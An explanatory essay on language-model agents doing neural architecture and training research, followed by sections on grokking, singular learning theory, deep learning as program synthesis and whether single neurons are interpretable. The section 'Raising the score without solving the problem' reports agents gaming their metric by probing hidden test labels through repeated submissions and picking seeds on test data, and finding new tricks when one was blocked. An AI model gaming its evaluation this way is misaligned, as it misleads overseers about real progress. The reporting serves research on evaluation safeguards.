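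Most of these are settings rather than parts of the architecture. Karpathy acknowledged that without more specific instructions the agent mainly tuned what was already there, though it also tried changes such as a different activation function. He also found that it tended not to pursue open-ended research directions.

The result on the larger model is the best evidence that the gains are real, since some of 700 attempts would beat the old score by luck. In one early run, the agent even kept a change of the random seed from 42 to 137 as an improvement, but seed 137 didn't help in a later run. Kahn doesn't compare the agent with an ordinary tuning program given the same GPU time, either for this result or for a 19% gain that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported after 37 experiments on company data.

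### Code as a search space

Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the automated tuning that companies had used for years. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

A search over a fixed menu of operations can swap them at random because every candidate runs. If a program changed random characters in a training file, nearly every edit would crash it. Language models make code searchable because they have learned from a great deal of working code, and most of their edits make some sense. They can also read an error message and try again.

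An agent can still work from a menu, as Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, shows on a large scale. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed systems to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. For each experiment they filled in a form. It offered six pretrained models for extracting features from the video, five kinds of network for processing the sequence, four ways to pool the result and three loss functions, as well as four training settings with 4, 3, 5 and 5 options:

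$$6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times (4 \times 3 \times 5 \times 5) = 108{,}000$$

There were also continuous settings, such as the learning rate. The agents completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days, using 3,227 GPU-hours. This search is closer to Zoph and Le's, with a language model in place of the controller, than to *autoresearch*.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* combines the two approaches in a system called AgentNAS. A language model first writes up to 160 complete networks and gets a score for each. It then turns the best one into a template with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot, which allows at most $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, combinations. A conventional evolutionary search then tries up to 160 of them. AgentNAS beat all the published baselines, including networks that experts had designed for the task, on 11 of 17 tasks. Seven of the 17 came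 from a benchmark where the language model had no description of what the data represented. On those seven, its average error was 13.06%, compared with 15.04% for the best of six conventional searches, chosen separately for each task.

The template seems to matter more than the method that searches it. On CIFARTile, a task whose pictures are each made of four CIFAR-10 images, random search had an error of 11.28% after 160 attempts in the language model's space. In a much more general space built from a grammar of basic operations, its error was 69.10% after 1,000 attempts. The language model also chose the training settings, which may explain part of the gap.

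A conventional search is still limited to the alternatives that the model wrote. In one template for a fluid-flow task, all the versions of the most important layers mixed information between channels in the same way, so the search had no useful options to choose between. Weaker models had more trouble. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B designed good networks, but some of the alternatives it wrote were defective, and the search made its designs worse on five of six tasks.

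### What produced the gains

Agents usually change the training settings along with the architecture, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* tests this by taking the first network the language model wrote and letting the model tune only that network's training settings for 160 attempts. The table compares the resulting test error, in percent, with the error from 160 attempts in which the model could change the network too.

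| Task | First network | Settings only | Network and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (images projected onto a sphere) | 77.32 | 68.41 | 45.08 |
| NinaPro (hand movements from muscle signals) | 13.81 | 10.32 | 8.35 |
| CIFARTile | 69.64 | 57.23 | 11.20 |
| Chesseract (results of chess games) | 44.57 | 40.93 | 33.84 |
| Language | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Architecture clearly matters here, and a sixth task, which uses a different measure of error, shows the same pattern. The exception is Language, where the first network was already nearly perfect on the test data. The search chose another network because it did better on the validation data, but that network did worse on the test data.

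The evolutionary search that follows adds much less. Over ten seeds it lowered the average error by 2.2 points on Spherical (p = 0.014), 2.0 on Chesseract (p = 0.005) and 1.3 on CIFARTile (p = 0.042), and it didn't help on the other three tasks. Only the Chesseract gain meets the threshold of about 0.008 set by a Bonferroni correction for six tasks. The main results on Spherical come from a single seed, where the search lowered the error by 6.4 points, nearly three times the ten-seed average.

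Li reports that the choice of feature extractor and sequence network explained 94% of the variation in scores among 838 experiments completed after the last software bug was fixed. Li takes this as evidence that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

But a share of variance depends on which experiments someone runs. Suppose one design averages 0.9 and another 0.5, and scores for each vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the experiments use each design, the variance between designs is 0.04 and the variance within them is 0.01, so the choice of design explains 80% of the total. If 95% of the experiments use the better design, it explains only 43%. When Li took ten experiments from each combination, the share fell from 94% to 50%.

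Most of the effect also came from the feature extractor. Among the experiments that used the best one, V-JEPA 2, the choice of sequence network explained only 3.5% of the variation. V-JEPA 2 was pretrained on video, while the alternatives were pretrained on images. Switching to it changes the weights and the pretraining data as well as the structure, so the 94% can't be credited to architecture alone.

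The agents did pick better than chance, with a best score of 0.985 after 50 experiments, compared with 0.965 for configurations drawn at random. Li measures this with average precision, for which 1 is perfect, and the scale is evidently different from the one on which the best configuration overall scored 0.9245. Drawing at random from configurations the agents had already proposed did slightly better, at 0.988. The agents' main contribution was therefore to exclude bad regions of the search space, much as people do when they define one.

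The longest of these records comes from a single agent that worked for about ten weeks. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) asked the agent to improve an unusual vision transformer whose attention compares channels (the separate feature maps within a layer) rather than positions in the image. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours.

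On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change the agent kept, adding fully connected layers after the attention layers, accounts for 80% of that gain. Ordinary transformers have these layers, but the starting design lacked them. Adjusting the training settings gave another 10% of the gain, and the other changes had small effects. Switching to SwiGLU, for example, added 0.12 points. The network also grew from 1.72 to 5.81 million weights, so some of the gain is due to size.

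On ImageNet, the agent raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% over 18 experiments. The improved network has 20% more weights. In their instructions, Safdar and Saadeldin had suggested testing several seeds, but the agent never did, so the 0.26-point gain could easily be noise.

### Getting stuck

An agent that keeps an edit only if it helps stops at a local optimum, as graduate student descent does. If a change helps only in combination with another, the agent undoes it before trying the other. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's caution to this rule. In the first phase, four of the first six ideas worked, with an average gain of 5.7 points. Six of the last 29 worked, with an average gain of 0.17 points.

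Late in the ImageNet phase, the agent wrote in its log that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another small variation on the current design. After a bold idea failed, it went back to small variations until someone prompted it again.

In the first phase, the researchers got accuracy to rise again by giving the agent access to scientific papers and explicitly allowing it to change the code. The share of ideas that involved new code went from 5% to 76%. The researchers made both changes at once, so the case study can't show how much the papers mattered.

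Another remedy is to keep the abandoned designs and return to them. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) stores every design in a family tree. Starting from the root, the search follows the most promising branch until it reaches a design with room for another child. One language model then proposes a variation on that design and another writes the code. The value of a branch is the average score of the best fraction of its members.

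An example shows why they use a fraction. Suppose one branch has scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another has four scores of 0.6. If a branch's value is the average of its best quarter of scores, the search prefers the first branch, at 0.9 to 0.6. After four more scores of 0.2, that branch's best quarter is 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55, so the search moves to the other branch. Using only the best score would keep the search on the first branch however many more failures followed, while averaging all the scores would have moved it to the other branch at once.

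With 100 designs per run, this rule averaged 97.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three runs. Always continuing from the best child gave 96.77%, and asking the model for a new design each time, without any history, gave 96.71%. The tree search therefore improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point over using the language model with no search strategy.

Longer runs of up to 300 designs found a network with an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 in 0.63 GPU-days and another with an error of 15.09% on CIFAR-100 in 1.02 GPU-days. Real and colleagues had needed 3,150 GPU-days to find a network with an error of 2.55% on CIFAR-10. But the new networks, with 7.0 and 7.7 million weights, are larger than every competitor whose size the paper lists, and the competitors' results come from papers that used different training recipes. A smaller network is more convincing, since it had an error of 2.38% on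 CIFAR-10 with 2.25 million weights, compared with 2.76% for DARTS with 3.3 million.

### Familiar proposals

Even with a good rule for choosing what to develop next, a search is limited by what the language model proposes. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a model writing whole networks tended to reuse familiar patterns, so they took decisions away from it step by step. In their system, an algorithm picks where to change the network and roughly how, and the language model fills in the details so that the result runs. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories after each search had tried 100 networks, each trained for one pass through the data.

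| How the search makes a new network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting network, no search | 24.21 |
| Language model writes the whole network | 28.62 |
| Language model chooses one change to a tree of modules | 33.44 |
| Algorithm chooses the direction, with prompts that follow or oppose the model's preferences | 34.00 |
| Same, plus prompts that leave the model very little to decide | 36.18 |
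| Same, plus repeating kinds of change that worked before | 38.86 |
| Same, plus learning which kinds of change succeed most often | 40.78 |

The system drew on 1,422 modules from public code libraries. When it was limited to basic modules and those of the starting network, accuracy was 33.21%. Much of its success therefore came from components other people had designed. The study used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and stronger models may need less supervision. The table doesn't show the spread between runs.

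They don't seem to be free of the problem, though. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran nine agents in parallel, all based on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. When each one started with a different, loosely worded research direction, they stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score. But they did worse with more detailed guidance, whether a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas written in advance, than without it.

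### Raising the score without solving the problem

An agent that tries hundreds of things to raise a score will sometimes succeed in ways that have nothing to do with the purpose of the research. A well-documented case is the nine agents, whose task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one could reach 80%, a result of 75% closes 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

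Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents were searching for a training method rather than an architecture, but they followed the same loop.

The agents had no access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score. Some identified the five predictions they were least sure of, changed them one at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. With 1,000 test examples and the 20-point gap above, each corrected answer would add 0.005 to the score. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one that scored best on the test data, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

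Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat, but they predicted none of these tricks. When they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers' best safeguard was to try the finished ideas on different kinds of data. The method with the highest score also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked only on mathematics, so the 0.97 reflects some real progress. But when they tried one of the other top methods in Anthropic's production training, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted it well enough.

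*autoresearch* doesn't let the agent change the scoring code, which rules out the crudest ways of cheating. But the agent can still gradually fit its choices to the same validation text, and the rules also allowed the lucky seed.

Bugs can also make an agent's scores misleading. In Li's system, the evaluation program used the wrong split of the data for 8,730 experiments, which contaminated the test set. The software also ignored the choice of loss function and always used the same pooling method, so an agent comparing scores would naturally conclude that neither choice made a difference. The agents fixed 52 of 64 crashes on the first attempt, but people had to find the errors that didn't cause crashes.

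### Were learning algorithms a job for people?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that people would design the learning algorithms behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than have a blind outer search discover one, as evolution discovered the brain, without anyone understanding it. He preferred to compare the genome to the code of a machine-learning project, because both specify a learner that acquires most of its abilities through experience. In his account, people write the code, training sets the weights, and an automated outer search at most adjusts a few settings that people can interpret, such as hyperparameters or a choice of architecture.

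This division of labour makes sense because the code for a transformer is short enough for one person to read, while its weights may run to billions of numbers that nobody could write. The searches of the 2010s fit Byrnes's account well, since much of their success came from the search spaces that people had written.

The results from 2026 only partly fit this view. Karpathy's agent mostly tuned, Li's agents filled in a form, and Safdar and Saadeldin's agent mostly adapted published ideas. None of these studies found anything comparable to the step from the LSTM to the transformer. In AgentNAS, though, the language model wrote the network and the alternatives, a job Byrnes had reserved for people, and an automated search then chose among them.

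So the split between designing and tuning has held up better than the prediction about who does the designing. The code of a learning algorithm is short, and many papers explain how such algorithms work, so designing one suits a language model trained on those papers and that code as well as it suits people. The published experiments are weak evidence about what agents will eventually design, because they test small networks and use language models that are no longer the strongest.

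Byrnes's argument is still persuasive on the question of understanding. An agent's changes are readable code, unlike the result of a search over raw weights. Karpathy limits the agent to one file partly to keep its changes easy to review, and reviewers can see that it moved a normalisation step or changed a seed. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with ideas would have. They expect the ideas to be harder to understand and check if agents are rewarded only for results.

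Someone still has to read the changes an agent makes to the code. An agent that makes 700 changes in two days works faster than most people would want to review them, and the errors in Li's software remained through thousands of experiments even though the code was readable.

### Effects on the pace of research

An 11% saving on a small model would hardly change the pace of AI research. The companies' figures are much larger, but they cover all kinds of research and engineering, not only architecture. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its headline figure from Anthropic's securities filing, which also reports that the daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in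 August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project and becomes ten times faster. The project then takes $0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64$ of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast. In *autoresearch*, each training run lasts five minutes however quickly the agent writes code, and at a large company the important runs take far longer.

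Measuring results is therefore more informative than counting lines. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

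By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported a month earlier that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one new model's above-trend score to more compute and better organisation. In late November, however, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

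The two companies may differ in how much research they hand over to AI. They also measure progress differently, and METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where agents can check their own work and improvement may be fastest. None of the figures separates architecture from data, training methods or compute, so we can't tell whether agents are finding better architectures or mainly speeding up the rest of the research.

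## Finding discrete structure in trained weights

Reading a network's code doesn't tell you how it will solve a problem once trained, because that depends on the weights. In a few cases, researchers have analysed a trained network and found that its weights carry out a recognisable algorithm that nobody programmed. If this happens generally, gradient descent does its own discrete search, arriving at one algorithm rather than another through tiny changes to continuous weights while the architecture stays fixed.

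### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood example is a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 60 and 70 make 17. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trains on about 30% of them. It soon gets all the training pairs right while doing no better than chance on the rest. If training continues long enough, accuracy on the other pairs jumps to almost 100% over a few thousand steps, an effect researchers call grokking.

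Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network treats addition as rotation. Its first layer places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and records the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. Totals above 112 wrap round by themselves, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. The middle of the network combines the cosines and sines with two identities from school trigonometry:

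$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last step gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is correct. On a single circle, the closest wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998, so the margin is tiny. The network widened the margin by adding up the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

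A pattern in the weights could be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether it did. The network could no longer do the task when they removed the five frequencies from its output, but its loss fell when they removed the other 51. They also replaced most neurons' activity with values from a simple trigonometric formula, and the accuracy stayed the same.

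Memorising and rotating fit the training pairs equally well, so the training loss can't explain why the network switched. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, caused the switch by making a large store of memorised answers hard to maintain. The rotation circuit forms while the memorised answers are still there, and accuracy on new pairs jumps at about the time those answers disappear.

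Later work complicated this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different algorithm for the same task. These networks average the two points on the circle, and the average lies at

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right) \times \left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of this point gives the sum, but its distance from the centre is almost zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. The network has to rely on other circles for those pairs. Networks with ordinary attention tended to multiply, and networks whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight tended to average. The architecture therefore affected which algorithm training found, even though both kinds learned the task.

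*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, by Dmitry Vaintrob, describes a more recent analysis of wide networks trained on squared error. To a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are drawn at random from one fixed distribution, and the outputs are correct because the errors of many neurons average out. Circles and angles still appear in this account, but the computation is more like an average of many rough calculations than a single neat circuit.

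### Learning as a search for programs

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) proposes that deep learning in general searches for simple programs that explain the data, and that addition on a circle is one example. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. The claim is about what training adds to the architecture, which is itself made of simple pieces. An analogy is a configurable chip, where the manufacturer supplies a generic grid of components and an engineer's settings turn it into a particular circuit.

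The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, developed in the 1960s. It weights every program that reproduces the data by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so a program 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. No computer can carry this out in full, and even rough versions take exponential time. Furman suggests that gradient descent somehow reaches similar results with less computation.

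Furman's direct evidence comes from examining the parts of trained networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, a neuron that responds to dog heads gets its strongest inputs from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car neuron draws on neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. The same edge detectors serve many different objects, much as a program calls one subroutine from several places.

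There is also indirect evidence. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures with random labels. It fitted the labels almost perfectly but learned nothing that applied to new pictures. The same network did well on new pictures when it was trained on real labels. A fixed measure of the architecture's capacity can't account for both results. On Furman's account, real labels have a short explanation and the network finds it. Random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten categories take about 166,000 bits to write down, and no much shorter program can produce them.

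This fits well, but any theory in which networks prefer simple functions would predict the same thing. The direct evidence is more specific to programs, but Furman accepts that such clean results are rare and suggests that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. Someone who probed single transistors in a games console would find one that helped keep score, draw figures and play sounds, and might conclude that the chip had no orderly program. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any disorder inside a network can count as a program in an unfamiliar form.

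### What counts as a program in a space of weights

Furman names two unsolved problems. The first is that programs are discrete and weights are continuous. A table of all 12,769 sums and the rotation method are different programs that compute the same function, so the difference between them has to be in the weights. But if you gradually change the weights from a setting that memorises to one that rotates, the outputs change smoothly, and there is no obvious point at which the first program stops and the second starts.

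Degeneracy may help us find discrete structure in trained weights. A setting of the weights is degenerate if the weights can move at least slightly in some direction without changing the network's output for any input. The simplest case is a dead neuron, which never activates, so its outgoing weights can take any value with no effect. A network with 100 neurons, 10 of them dead, behaves like a network with 90. Degeneracy therefore lets one fixed architecture implement programs of different sizes, and the number of dead neurons is a whole number even though the weights are continuous.

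Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses degeneracy to measure complexity. It asks how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as we demand a loss closer to the minimum. If the volume within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, then $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1:

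| Loss near the minimum | $\lambda$ | Share of settings with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 0.008% |
| $w_1^2$ ($w_2$ has no effect) | 1/2 | 1% |
| $w_1^4$ ($w_2$ has no effect) | 1/4 | 10% |

All three networks have two weights, but good settings are over a thousand times more common in the most degenerate one. A lower $\lambda$ means a simpler solution, in that fewer things have to be set precisely.

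The theory assumes Bayesian learning, which keeps every setting of the weights in play and shifts probability towards the ones that fit. With $n$ training examples, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the region's lowest average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and $\lambda = 10$, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 50$. With 10,000 examples the totals are about 1,192 and 1,461, so the simple solution wins. With 100,000 they are about 11,115 and 10,576, and the complicated one wins. The switch comes at roughly 43,000 examples. A learner of this kind would move from one solution to another abruptly as data accumulated, without anyone having told it to count programs.

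### How small steps could find one

The second problem is that gradient descent isn't Bayesian. It updates a single setting of the weights using only the slope at that point, so it can't compare volumes. In a reply to a commenter, Furman suggests another way for degeneracy to matter. The loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute, so it has no slope in directions that leave the function unchanged, and hardly any in directions that barely change it. Gradient descent would tend to get stuck near degenerate settings, which Bayesian learning also favors.

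Getting stuck somewhere simple is useful only if the simple solution is also good. The toy network that computes $2uv$, for example, is degenerate when both weights are zero, which is why gradient descent could never leave that bad solution. Something has to lead training past the bad simple solutions to the good ones. Furman guesses that this depends on the parameter-function map. Programs that share parts may lie close together, with simple ones on the way to more complicated ones, so that training can add one piece at a time. Furman calls this speculative, and nobody has yet defined what it would mean for two programs to be close.

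One commenter described a type of problem where finding part of the solution doesn't help. Suppose each input has 50 bits, and the label says whether an odd number of ones appears among ten of them, but the learner doesn't know which ten. The rule is very short, since 34 bits are enough to specify the ten positions, but there are about 10 billion ways to choose them. Knowing nine of the ten is no better than knowing none, because the last bit flips the answer half the time. Gradient descent takes on the order of $n^k$ steps to find $k$ relevant bits among $n$, which is close to the best that known methods of this type can do. The commenter also recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine $k$ easy judgements about pictures using the same odd-or-even rule. It stopped learning at around $k = 4$, but managed up to 20 when it also received the correct answer to each judgement.

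Furman agreed and added a harder case. A large network can encode a pseudorandom number generator in its weights. Bayesian learning would find that solution from a modest amount of data. If gradient descent could find it in a reasonable time, it could also break the cryptography that relies on such generators. So gradient descent will not find some short programs, and the hypothesis can't be that training finds the shortest program that fits the data. At most, training finds short programs that it can assemble in steps that each lower the loss. This narrower claim is more plausible but less like Solomonoff induction.

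### Disputes about the theory and the words

Vaintrob accepts singular learning theory as mathematics but doubts that it describes real networks. Its predictions hold when the number of examples goes to infinity while the number of weights stays fixed. Real networks have so many weights that, in the worst case, the predictions might become accurate only with exponentially many examples.

The theory also requires the degeneracy to be exact. The loss $w^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$. Suppose we add a small term to get $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$. Below about $w = 0.01$ the added term is the larger one, so in the limit of infinite data $\lambda$ is 1/2, as if there were no special degeneracy. But the loss there is around $10^{-8}$, so it would take roughly 100 million examples to detect the added term. At any ordinary scale the network would look as though $\lambda$ were 1/4. Similarly, a nearly dead neuron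 behaves like a dead one for practical purposes, but it counts as alive in the infinite-data limit.

Vaintrob gives two cases where the predictions seem to fail. The first is the analysis of modular addition with random draws, where the main term comes from the spread of weights across many neurons instead of from any one degenerate point. The second is approximating a large table of weights by a product of two smaller tables. The theory works well if the large table has a few strong components and the rest are exactly zero. In real networks, the strength of the $i$-th component falls off roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the thousandth component still has 6% of the strength of the first and is almost exactly as strong as the 999th, so there is no natural cutoff.

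These objections apply to the explanation but not to the measurements. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that an estimate of $\lambda$ tracked the length of the algorithm in networks that had learned modular addition, and differed between networks that generalised and those that memorised. Vaintrob would call such quantities thermodynamic, since physicists use similar ones for systems with many parts. Furman also notes that the classical results cover only Bayesian learning. Estimates of $\lambda$ are useful, but no agreed theory explains them yet.

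Other commenters asked what the word "program" adds. One said that a network with its weights is already a program, and that every setting of the weights in a given architecture has the same length. Perhaps the claim is only that networks learn simple functions. Furman replied that there is an effective program between the weights and the function they compute. Two settings of the weights can compute the same function but have different slopes around them, so they will train differently from then on. This is a good reason to distinguish the program from the function, though it relies on a definition of "effective program" that doesn't exist yet. A commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis read the essay as saying that programs are a kind of curve, which would be trivial. Furman answered that fitting a polynomial is also curve-fitting, but nobody would call it a search through programs.

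The commenter who had asked about program length also made a point that is harder to answer. Architecture and augmented data clearly affect how well networks generalise, as the experiments on image classification and parity showed, but neither should matter much if networks have a universal preference for simplicity. Simplicity always depends on the language in which the programs are written, and the architecture seems to supply much of that language. Furman's hypothesis can accommodate this, but then its explanation of learning depends on the choice of structure.

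### Can people read single neurons?

If trained networks contain programs, reading them requires knowing what their parts are. By the early 2020s, most researchers had given up on neurons, the obvious candidates, because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network could store more concepts than it has neurons by assigning them to directions that are nearly perpendicular. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly so, though concepts stored this way would interfere with one another somewhat. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts, and researchers would have to train a second model to separate them.

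In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people who had proposed that explanation, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata reports on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. By this count, about 90% of cases have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Much of what had looked like arbitrary mixing arose as neurons came to detect associated things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks they share a V shape.

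Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. When there was less room, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. If this holds up, some of the disorder that researchers had taken for a general feature of learning came from a particular choice of architecture.

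The size of the change is hard to judge. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the 1.7% was for that model, and Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the increase. But the tools and the standard for "one meaning" have also changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the standard is too loose and that several of the examples still look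 polysemantic.

That worry is reasonable, since a clever enough reader can find a theme in almost any list. A better test is whether a description predicts anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A separate model, given only a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. However, even a roughly right description would be enough to tell those passages from random text. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with activity simulated from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage from switching it off that such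 a repair could fix.

Weak activity is harder to describe, so it matters how much the network depends on it. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They consider this modest, but one change that Zhao and colleagues tested raised the loss by less and still badly damaged benchmark accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

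In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the output towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts in different texts.

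They also found that facts are spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the neuron descriptions are useful but incomplete.

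Nanda's other objection, in the Hindustan Times report, is that descriptions of individual neurons leave out how the neurons work together. A neuron for pointed objects might look harmless and still play a part in a dangerous plan when it is active together with another harmless-looking neuron. Similarly, someone could correctly label every neuron in the modular addition network as a wave of a certain frequency and still not see that the network was adding.

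### Why neurons might be natural units

The architecture may partly explain why there are readable neurons. Suppose a layer computes two quantities, $p$ and $q$, and passes them on without an activation function. It could just as well store the mixtures $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt{2}$. The next layer's weights can undo the mixing exactly, so nothing would favour storing one quantity in each neuron.

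An activation function that acts on each neuron separately breaks this symmetry. Suppose $p = 1$, $q = 2$, and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. If each quantity has its own neuron, both pass through unchanged. If the neurons instead hold the mixtures $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt{2}$, their values are about 2.12 and −0.71, and the second becomes 0. When the next layer undoes the mixing, it gets 1.5 for both $p$ and $q$. Gradient descent is therefore somewhat more likely to line up useful quantities with single neurons. The gated layers in recent language models also work entry by entry, so the same reasoning applies to them.

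Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly distinguishes between two parts of a transformer. The fully connected layers apply their activation function to each neuron. The residual stream, the running total that residual connections carry from layer to layer, has no such step. Linsefors expects compression by superposition in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in the neurons. Compression in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

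The argument is weaker for concepts that rarely occur together. If $p$ is almost always zero when $q$ is nonzero, a neuron can represent both with little damage, which was the original argument for superposition. So the activation function makes neurons special but doesn't guarantee that each has one meaning, and only audits of trained networks can show how often that happens. Even if nearly all neurons are readable, they exchange information through the residual stream, which on Linsefors's account stays compressed.

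## Choosing structures that people can understand and control

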